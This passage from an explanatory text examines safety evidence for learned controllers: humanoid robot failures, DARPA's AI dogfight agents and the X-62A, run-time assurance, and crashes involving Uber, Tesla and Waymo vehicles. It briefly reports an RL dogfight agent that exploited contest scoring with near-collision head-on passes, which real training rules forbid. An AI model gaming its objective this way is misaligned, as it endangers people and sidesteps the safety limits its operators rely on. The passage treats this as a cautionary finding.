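Certified networks could fail too. Networks from the first stage of training had passed the same 1% test on the original ellipsoid, but the one trained without noise couldn't stabilize the cart's pole in a deployment test. Neither first-stage quadrotor network completed the course in a second, more detailed simulator, and one crashed. The change of simulator was enough to expose these quadrotor failures, though the course may also have taken the drone outside the small region that the certificate covered.

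The results of Curcio and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that a larger verified region is "essential" for zero-shot transfer. The later networks had trained for longer as well as on larger regions, and the first-stage network trained with noise did complete the cart task. The team ran no uncertified RL policy on hardware, so the experiment can't show whether failing the statistical test predicts failure on a real machine. They also didn't test a humanoid, which they leave to future work.

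### Humanoid failures on hardware

Videos of failing humanoids spread widely, but reports rarely establish the cause. In May 2025, one video showed what appeared to be a Unitree H1, a 1.8-metre, 47 kg robot, thrashing its limbs while tethered to a stand near two workers. According to Boing Boing's *humanoid robot goes haywire attacks human workers* (2025), the robot stopped moving after a worker pulled the crane back and left the robot hanging. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggests that the tether at the robot's head may have disturbed its balance, causing it to make violent corrections as if it were falling, or that the workers may have run a program that went wrong. Unitree had not confirmed either explanation.

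A video shows another H1 thrashing on its crane in July 2025 until the whole apparatus falls over, narrowly missing technicians. The robot belonged to REK, a robot-combat company. In *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025), REK's Cix Liv explained that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" and called this human error. The video remains unverified, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

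If Liv is right, the robot's controller was working outside the conditions it was meant for. A policy trained only with the robot's feet on the ground learns how pushing with a leg moves the body in that situation. When the robot hangs from a crane, the same push has a different effect, and the next correction may make matters worse. This explanation is plausible, but Liv didn't give it, and Ngo doesn't say whether the policy was trained with RL. A perfectly accurate simulator would not have prevented such an accident unless the engineers had also simulated a hanging robot.

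In August 2026, a humanoid broke at the waist while practising for the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) identifies it as an H1 and says it veered off the track and hit equipment near the finish. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a robot that ran at full speed into a padded wall, stumbled backwards and fell, throwing sparks. It also mentions a second robot, a new Unitree model, that failed to stop and hit an electrical box. Neither report gives a technical finding about the cause or blames a learned policy.

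Robots also hit the wall during the competition itself. 人民網's *人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか* (2026), an article from the Japanese edition of the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily*, explains why. A sprinting humanoid leans so far forward that braking hard would throw it onto its face, and its control program usually prioritizes balance over braking. It also starts to slow down only after its sensors detect the finish line, whereas a human runner prepares a second or two earlier. The winner covered 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 metres per second. At that speed, a robot travels about 3.5 metres during a 0.3-second delay.

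The rules also made braking less important. A robot's time counted once it crossed the line, and the organizers had put up a soft wall to stop the robots. The collisions therefore resulted partly from a choice to favour speed over stopping, and they are poor evidence that the policy failed unexpectedly when transferred from simulation. They do show that a policy can be very good at the task its designers set and still be dangerous in a corridor with people.

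Two months later, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a demonstration. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) includes no comment from the company on the cause. The policy, a motor, the floor or a weak part could have caused the accident.

### What a wide range of simulators leaves out

Despite these failures, controllers trained in simulation have a strong record of working on physical robots. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Faster, Cheaper Way to Teach a Humanoid Robot to Walk* describes a 2026 controller that took a humanoid across varied surfaces. Its lead developer, Feiyang Wu, was surprised by how well it worked, even on surfaces missing from its training. Zhang, Tao and Sun (2026) report in *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* that 2,056 robots competed at the Beijing games. The best time for 400 metres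 fell from 88 seconds in 2025 to 38 seconds.

Unexpected behaviour in simulation can also be useful on hardware. X-Humanoid's engineers had planned a human-style arm swing for their running robot, but in simulation the policy learned to run with the robot's hands held high near its face. Han told Global Times that this puts less load on the shoulders, and the robot won its 400-metre final running this way. An odd gait therefore does not by itself indicate that a policy is exploiting a simulator error.

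Domain randomization helps because a policy trained on a range of friction values has to work across that range and cannot rely on a single value. If the real robot's parameters lie within the ranges used in training, and the simulator includes every effect that matters, the real robot resembles another simulated robot.

Success across many simulated robots doesn't guarantee that a policy will work on a particular real robot. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of simulated runs. Every robot might fail once in a hundred runs, or one robot in a hundred might fail every time. The average is the same, but in the second case a real robot that resembles the failing one would fall on every run.

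Tests in simulation can also miss failures that require a rare combination of conditions. Suppose five parameters vary independently and a policy fails only when all five are in the worst tenth of their ranges. That happens in one simulated robot out of 100,000, so 10,000 test runs have only about a 10% chance of including such a case. These conditions may occur together much more often on a real robot because they can share a cause. Hard use, for instance, can heat the motors, drain the battery and wear down the soles at the same time.

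Widening the randomization ranges doesn't add effects that the simulator leaves out. No setting for friction can represent a jammed joint or a loose cable. A simulator that always starts with the robot standing on the ground doesn't prepare a policy for hanging from a crane, however widely the robot's mass varies. Curcio and colleagues note that very broad randomization can also introduce scenarios that no policy could solve, which makes training less stable and can worsen performance.

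Engineers do not know how much a simulator differs from reality, but they could avoid this problem by counting failures on real robots. They rarely publish such counts. In *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a developer at the Beijing games says that falling is normal in competition and that his team trains its robots to get up again, but the article does not give the number of falls. Buyers also cannot yet rely on safety standards to require such figures. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key standards lag behind the technology.

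The 3/n rule applies to real hours as well as simulated runs, and it also determines how far a self-driving car must travel to demonstrate its safety. If ten humanoids each worked 300 hours without a dangerous fall, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of such falls is below one per 1,000 hours. This figure would hold only for similar robots doing similar work, and the count would have to restart after any substantial change to the policy.

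## Learned agents flying fighter aircraft

Engineers train policies to fly fighter aircraft in a simulator, as they do for humanoids, because they can't let a real aircraft crash hundreds of times while a policy learns. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which calls these policies agents, tested them in simulated dogfights in 2020 and in a real F-16 flying against another F-16 in 2023. A dogfight is a close-range battle in which each pilot tries to point the aircraft's gun at the other. Because the agents explored in simulation, the flights are evidence about the sim-to-real gap, not about whether an aircraft could survive trial and error.

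### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams built agents to fly simulated F-16s against each other. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White et al., 2022) describes how the organisers trained their own practice opponents by self-play. Each new agent fought stored copies of earlier versions, usually the more skilled ones. Once it won often enough, the organisers stored a copy of it too and continued training.

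Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, built the agent that came second. Fifty times per simulated second, it set the throttle and the controls for pitch, roll and yaw. It received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. An agent damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

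(3000 − d) / 2500.

The damage rate was zero at a range of 3,000 feet and highest at 500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or its altitude dropped below 1,000 feet. The altitude rule mattered because early agents repeatedly flew into the ground. One of the four finalists still crashed three times on the last day, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

The winning agent, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. A Heron engineer said in an online question-and-answer session reported by Aviation Today (2020) that the team had used only RL, and that the agent could adjust its aim fast enough to hit an oncoming opponent. The agent flew straight at the other aircraft, firing, and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. At a combined speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft cover 100 feet in about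 0.06 seconds, or three of the agent's control steps.

Real training rules would have forbidden this tactic. The Center for Public Integrity reports that pilots in training normally may not attack head-on or come within 500 feet of each other. These rules prevent collisions and keep pilots from flying through the debris of aircraft they have just shot down. But Heron's agent had not been trained to follow safety rules (The Washington Times, 2024), and the scoring favoured getting close. It learned the task as the contest defined it, much as the sprinting humanoids in Beijing learned to run fast but not how to stop.

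### From the simulator to the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 whose software can make it handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew it over several days against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. A safety pilot was on board to take control if necessary. DARPA had planned to test the agents on small drones first but skipped that stage, which saved a year or more. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The announcement doesn't describe the differences, so readers can't tell from it how large the sim-to-real gap was.

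Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 4,800 lines per flight (DefenseScoop, 2024). The total doesn't show how many separate revisions the team made, or how many of the lines belonged to the agents rather than the software around them. It may also miss some changes to the agents, because retraining a neural network changes its weights but not necessarily any code.

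The 21 flights therefore did not all use the same version of the controller. Even if they had, and none had included a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 13% per flight.

In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. The deputy commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, quoted by The Debrief, said the team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. In these passes the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were just over a second from colliding. The distance was still 20 times that of the closest passes in the simulator.

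Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the agent followed all the training rules. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won, according to The Washington Times. Heron's 5–0 result is weak evidence of how well the later agents fight, since they could not use Heron's main tactic.

The tests continued in 2024, and that May the Secretary of the Air Force rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it in pursuit of another jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). But *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, lists important elements that the X-62A's flights had not included, such as real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents.

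### How run-time assurance works

Proving by testing alone that an autonomous controller is safe could take hundreds of billions of hours, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022). Run-time assurance makes it unnecessary to prove that the neural network is safe, because a separate, simpler program monitors the aircraft and takes control from the network near a limit. Hobbs and colleagues, most of them from the Air Force Research Laboratory and its contractors, worked out the requirements for a hypothetical test in which an RL agent joins another aircraft in formation.

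Engineers first express every limit as a margin that must not fall below zero. For an altitude floor, the margin is the current altitude minus the minimum. For a load limit, it is the maximum load minus the current load, where load is the force on the pilot in multiples of normal weight, or g.

A margin for separation also has to account for speed. Suppose an aircraft is a distance d behind another, is closing at speed v, and can reduce that speed at a rate a. It will cover v²/(2a) before it stops closing, so its margin is

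h = d − d_min − v²/(2a),

where d_min is the smallest distance allowed. At a closing speed of 50 metres per second and a rate of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 250 metres. If the minimum is 150 metres, the program has to act before the gap shrinks to 400.

For a manoeuvring fighter, no short formula gives the room it needs in every situation. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead have the computer keep predicting what would happen if a backup controller took over at once. Their backup is a level 180° turn. It keeps the aircraft at a constant altitude and turns it away from any boundary ahead. In such a turn, with speed V and bank angle φ,

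load = 1 / cos φ

radius = V² / (g · tan φ).

In a level turn at 250 metres per second and a 60° bank, an aircraft has a turn radius of about 3.7 km and a load of 2 g. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary must therefore start turning at least 3.7 km before it, and a little earlier to allow time to roll. A 75° bank cuts the radius to 1.7 km but raises the load to 3.9 g.

The monitor calculates the smallest margin along the predicted path and checks that the path ends in a state that the backup can keep safe from then on. It combines the two into one number, h_I. If h_I is positive, the backup would still work. The states with h_I of zero or more form a safe set that is forward invariant under the backup controller.

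The simplest arrangement switches to the backup when h_I gets too small. Singletary and colleagues blend the two sets of commands:

u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup

λ = e^(−β · max(0, h_I)).

Here u_pilot is the command from the human or agent, and β sets how close to the limit the backup begins to take effect. The backup contributes about 5% of the command when β·h_I is 3 and about half when it is 0.7. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Other safety filters adjust each action by solving an optimisation problem.

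Two more protections surround this program on the X-62A. Its simulation system confines experiments to a smaller range of conditions than an F-16 can fly in, and automatic safety trips disconnect the experimental software if it goes outside them. The aircraft then handles like an ordinary F-16, with room left for the safety pilot to recover it. In the test that Hobbs and colleagues planned, only one of these parts was to be learned:

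| Part | Task | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses how to manoeuvre | Yes, by RL in simulation |
| Run-time assurance | Changes commands that would lead to a collision or out of the test area | No |
| Safety trips | Disconnect the experimental software | No |
| F-16 flight controls | Move the control surfaces | No |
| Safety pilot | Takes over if everything else fails | Human |

### Testing the safety layer in the air

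Singletary and colleagues tested their program on the X-62A over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. In one test, the program kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. The program passed all 14 tests, which also covered load limits, map boundaries and combinations of limits.

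The load test shows how a guarantee depends on its model. The program capped the command to keep the load between 0.2 and 4 g. In the team's model, the load follows the command with a simple lag and never overshoots it, so capping the command guarantees that the load stays within the limits. On the real aircraft, the load exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between command and response and still count the test as a success. An overshoot this small is harmless if the limit is set well below what the aircraft and pilot can stand, but according to the proof it could not happen. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

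A pilot who is trying to break the limits is a demanding test of a safety program, but not a complete substitute for a learned agent, which could change its commands many times a second in ways no human would. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined run-time assurance with an RL-trained network, but only in simulation. The network flew a model of the X-62A, derived from flight data, towards another aircraft, and the safety program had to steer it away.

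### The flights of 2026

In April 2026 an agent from Lockheed Martin steered the X-62A towards airborne targets, tracking them with a real sensor, an infrared pod. The agent made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). These flights filled one of the gaps the test pilot had listed the year before. In a second programme that month, the Test Pilot School installed an agent from an outside developer and tested improved safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.

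The Air Force's own account of both programmes, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026), doesn't mention how often the safety rules or the pilots intervened, or whether the aircraft broke any limits. It also doesn't explain how the developers trained the agents, so some of the intercepts may not be evidence about RL.

By July 2026 an agent was also flying an F-16 from VENOM, a programme that converts standard F-16s for autonomous flight. Unlike the one-of-a-kind X-62A, a VENOM aircraft is an ordinary F-16 with an added kit and unchanged core software. The pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) plans to use these aircraft to test several agents flying together. Its announcement gives no figures for interventions or limit violations either.

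None of these accounts reports an accident. Together with the 2023 dogfights, they are good evidence that agents trained in simulation can fly a real fighter safely inside an enforced envelope, with a pilot ready to take over. They are much weaker evidence of how safely the agents fly on their own. An agent that never came near a limit and one that the safety systems had to correct on every flight could both have produced 27 intercepts and no accidents. To distinguish these cases, the Air Force would have to publish how often each layer of protection took control, along with the flight hours and agent version.

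### The YFQ-42A crash

While the X-62A was making its intercepts, another programme lost a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics built to fly alongside crewed fighters. It crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. A joint review with the Air Force traced the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company corrected the software, and flights resumed on 21 May.

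The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot that could make sharp turns without overloading the aircraft. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft division, said the company's standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours, but on drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The new one had made only about 43 flights by the time of the interview.

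Trimble describes it as a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. This kind of controller uses a model of the aircraft to calculate the commands that will produce a required motion, so the model must include the correct weight. In a 4 g turn, for example, the wings must produce lift equal to four times the aircraft's weight. If the weight in the model is 20% too high, the controller will command 20% too much lift, and the load will be 4.8 g unless another part of the system corrects it. The aircraft also rotates around its centre of gravity, so an error in the position of that point upsets the balance between nose and tail. General Atomics did not give the size of the error or explain how it led to the crash.

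It would be a mistake to count this crash as a failure of learned control, because nothing in these accounts suggests that any part of the autopilot was learned. Inversion is a conventional method in which engineers supply the equations. The YFQ-42A has a separate "AI pilot", a program that other companies are developing to carry out manoeuvres on a human operator's directions. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) makes clear that the fault was in the layer below it, which handles the basics of flying.

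Hand-written flight software can also destroy an aircraft, as the X-15-3's adaptive controller helped to do in 1967. But the X-62A's record doesn't show that its learned agents were more reliable than the YFQ-42A's autopilot, which crashed. A controller that destroyed an aircraft once in every 43 flights, on average, would still have a 61% chance of completing the 21 flights of 2022 and 2023 without a loss. The X-62A also had a safety pilot, whereas the YFQ-42A had nobody on board.

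The YFQ-42A has since returned to testing, and *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that it had fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Its crash remains a warning for run-time assurance, which assumes that the software beneath the agent works. On the X-62A, the backup turn reaches the control surfaces through the aircraft's ordinary flight controls. If those controls had a fault like the YFQ-42A's, the monitor could command the right manoeuvre and the aircraft might still not fly it.

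## Learned driving systems on public roads

In the X-62A, a safety pilot sat ready to take over from the agent, and a safety driver can do the same in a car while a policy learns to drive it. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used a safety driver while training a policy by trial and error on a real vehicle. They describe this as the first time deep RL had driven a full-sized car.

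### A car that learned to stay in its lane

The experiment used a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing 500 kg, on a 250-metre stretch of private road. A neural network received a single image from a camera on the roof, along with the speed and steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed. A trial ended when the safety driver took control or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so the network received more reward if the car got further before the driver stepped in. The driver then put the car back in the middle of the lane while the on-board computer updated the network.

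To explore, the program added random variations to the network's commands. Kendall and colleagues had to tune this noise partly for the driver's comfort. Small variations that die away quickly are easier for the driver to anticipate, but larger ones let the program try a wider range of commands. The table gives the best result for each policy.

| Policy | Training trials | Training distance | Training time | Interventions in the test |
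|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | none | none | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 299 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 196 m | 15 min | 0 |

The last policy used a second network that reduced each image to a short list of numbers. Its 11 training trials averaged 18 metres. Their combined length was less than the road's, so none can have covered the whole road. The table leaves out the team's earlier work tuning the learning program in a simulator.

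The car learned without breaking anything, which counts against the claim that real machines break before they learn. But a safety driver prevented damage, and the car was travelling at less than three metres per second. The method also becomes less useful as the policy improves because, as Kendall and colleagues point out, a better policy needs fewer interventions from the driver, which leaves the program less to learn from.

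### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one Uber employee behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

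The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its label and past positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
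| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
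| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The driver turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Those positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road, even without a correct label. Uber's engineers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

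Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They defined an emergency as any situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software waited one second for the driver to act or for its own calculations to find another way to avoid the hazard. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent a collision, the software slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

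A rough calculation from the recorded speeds indicates that discarding the history probably contributed more to the crash than the delay did. Within its own braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. It had about 50 metres when the software first used the label "bicycle", but only about 22 when the software detected the emergency. Even if the car had braked within those limits from that point without the delay, it would have hit her at more than 30 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph.

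Uber's system switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever it controlled the car. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

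Uber relied on the driver as its main protection in an emergency. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The phone's account was streaming a television show. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching the road. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. She had completed that route 73 times in a self-driving car, and the NTSB treated her inattention as a typical effect of such experience.

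Different hand-written rules would have made this crash much less likely. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the impact. The company told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). That is weak evidence about other crashes, since the engineers revised the software knowing the details of this one. The unstable labels were a failure of perception, which is usually learned in systems like this. But they led to a fatal error because of rules that people had chosen, so the Tempe crash is poor evidence about what happens when a driving policy is learned.

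### One network from camera to steering wheel

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) uses hand-written rules for fewer of those choices. In recent versions, a neural network trained largely on recordings of human driving turns camera images into driving commands. No engineer has to decide what a bicycle in the next lane will do, but investigators may have fewer intermediate steps to examine, such as the changing labels that explained the Tempe crash. Kendall and colleagues had already noted that learning by imitation is limited because nobody can collect expert examples of every situation a car may meet.

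Most drivers who use FSD must supervise it by watching the road, as Uber's employee was supposed to. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including driving through red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. The reports covered 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. A year earlier, NHTSA had begun investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility. Such investigations can lead to a recall if the agency finds an unreasonable risk.

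Tesla has since removed the driver from some cars. On 3 September 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards. In October, the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incident reports and no crashes, and the agency had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

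In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal US crashes in federal records, which they reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Autopilot is Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system, so a count that combines the two is weak evidence about FSD. The records are also redacted, and a system that was switched on during a crash did not necessarily cause it.

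These figures can't show whether FSD is safer than a human driver. Fourteen crashes could be an excellent or a terrible record, depending on whether the cars drove a billion miles or a million. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, explains that companies must report their self-driving cars' crashes but not their mileage. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Even a crash rate for supervised FSD would measure the software and the human together, because alert drivers prevent some crashes by correcting the software's mistakes.

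### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. The cars use other sensors as well as cameras, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such a combination "indispensable". Waymo's record is therefore not evidence for or against driving with cameras alone.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities, whoever was at fault. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for humans, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco. It also varied by type of crash:

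| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |

The injury crash rate for human drivers is adjusted upward because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Some of Waymo's advantage also comes from driving between trips with no one in the car who could be injured. Neither factor can explain most of the difference, since Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys. That comparison uses no correction for unreported crashes and depends much less on whether anyone is in the car.

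The IIHS study gives independent support. Its researchers read each crash report from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all such crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

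Neither study covers freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101, south of San Francisco, on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

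Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as saying that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June to fix the problem. The ban will last until the company shows the DMV that a correction works.

Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site caused no collisions or injuries, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo nevertheless stopped driving on freeways everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeway service had been available in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas.

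The ban is consistent with the 82% figure because the DMV judged how dangerous the cars' driving was, whereas Waymo's analysis counts the crashes its cars have been involved in. That count wouldn't include a car that drove among road workers without hitting anyone, and it leaves out the type of road these cars were on.

### How many miles are enough?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are safe. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule that applies to simulated runs, a fleet can show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher if it drives n miles without a death, where

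n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time. She and Kalra concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

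Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the rate to within 20% with the same confidence, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human driving, that would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, since seat belts and airbags would still stop many crashes in driverless cars from becoming fatal. Because crashes are so much more common, he read RAND's graph as requiring only about a million miles. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a machine's crashes are no more deadly than a person's. A driverless car might have few minor collisions but occasionally fail to brake at all.

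Fleets are now large enough to check that assumption. Waymo's total rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June, and at that pace it could double in about 16 months. Waymo's published rates imply about 182 injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles, three of which caused a serious injury or a death. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, 58 of them serious. Roughly one in 60 of Waymo's injury crashes was therefore serious, compared with one in 18 for humans. Even allowing for chance in a count as small as three, the reduction in serious crashes is probably at least 85%.

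Waymo does not yet claim a lower death rate than human drivers. It combines deaths with serious injuries because it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Showing a lower death rate would take 275 million miles with no deaths, about 435 million with one, and about 578 million with two.

### Can a record stand in for a proof?

A driving record has a great advantage over the proofs in earlier sections because it doesn't depend on a model. The stability proof for the simulated X-15 left out the limit on how fast the tail could move. A car's record includes the effects of every worn brake, dirty lens and badly marked road the fleet has met, even those no engineer anticipated. Waymo's cars have now driven so far on city streets, with an injury crash rate so much lower than that of human drivers, that a proof seems unlikely to add anything to the claim that they have been safer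 there on average.

Critics can object that Waymo's safety record partly reflects software it no longer uses. Waymo pools data from all its software versions, which makes the estimates more precise but can hide a bad update. For example, if the newest version had driven a tenth of the miles and caused injury crashes at three times the rate of the others, an overall reduction of 82% in the injury crash rate would fall only to about 79%.

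Frequent software updates would leave enough miles on each version to detect a large rise in injury crashes, but too few to measure its death rate well. If Waymo replaced its software every month and only miles on the current version counted, each version would drive about 17 million miles at the company's present pace. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo at its usual rate about 11, so a version as dangerous as a human driver would be obvious within the month. But after 17 million miles without a death, one could conclude only that the death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is more than 16 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

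Before approving an update, Waymo tests the new version against its own criteria and explains in a document called a safety case why it considers the version safe enough. It uses crash data only as a later check on that process. This approach is sensible, but confidence in a new version then rests partly on simulation and the company's judgement. The repeated incidents in construction zones show that the process can fail, since Waymo's earlier correction did not work well enough.

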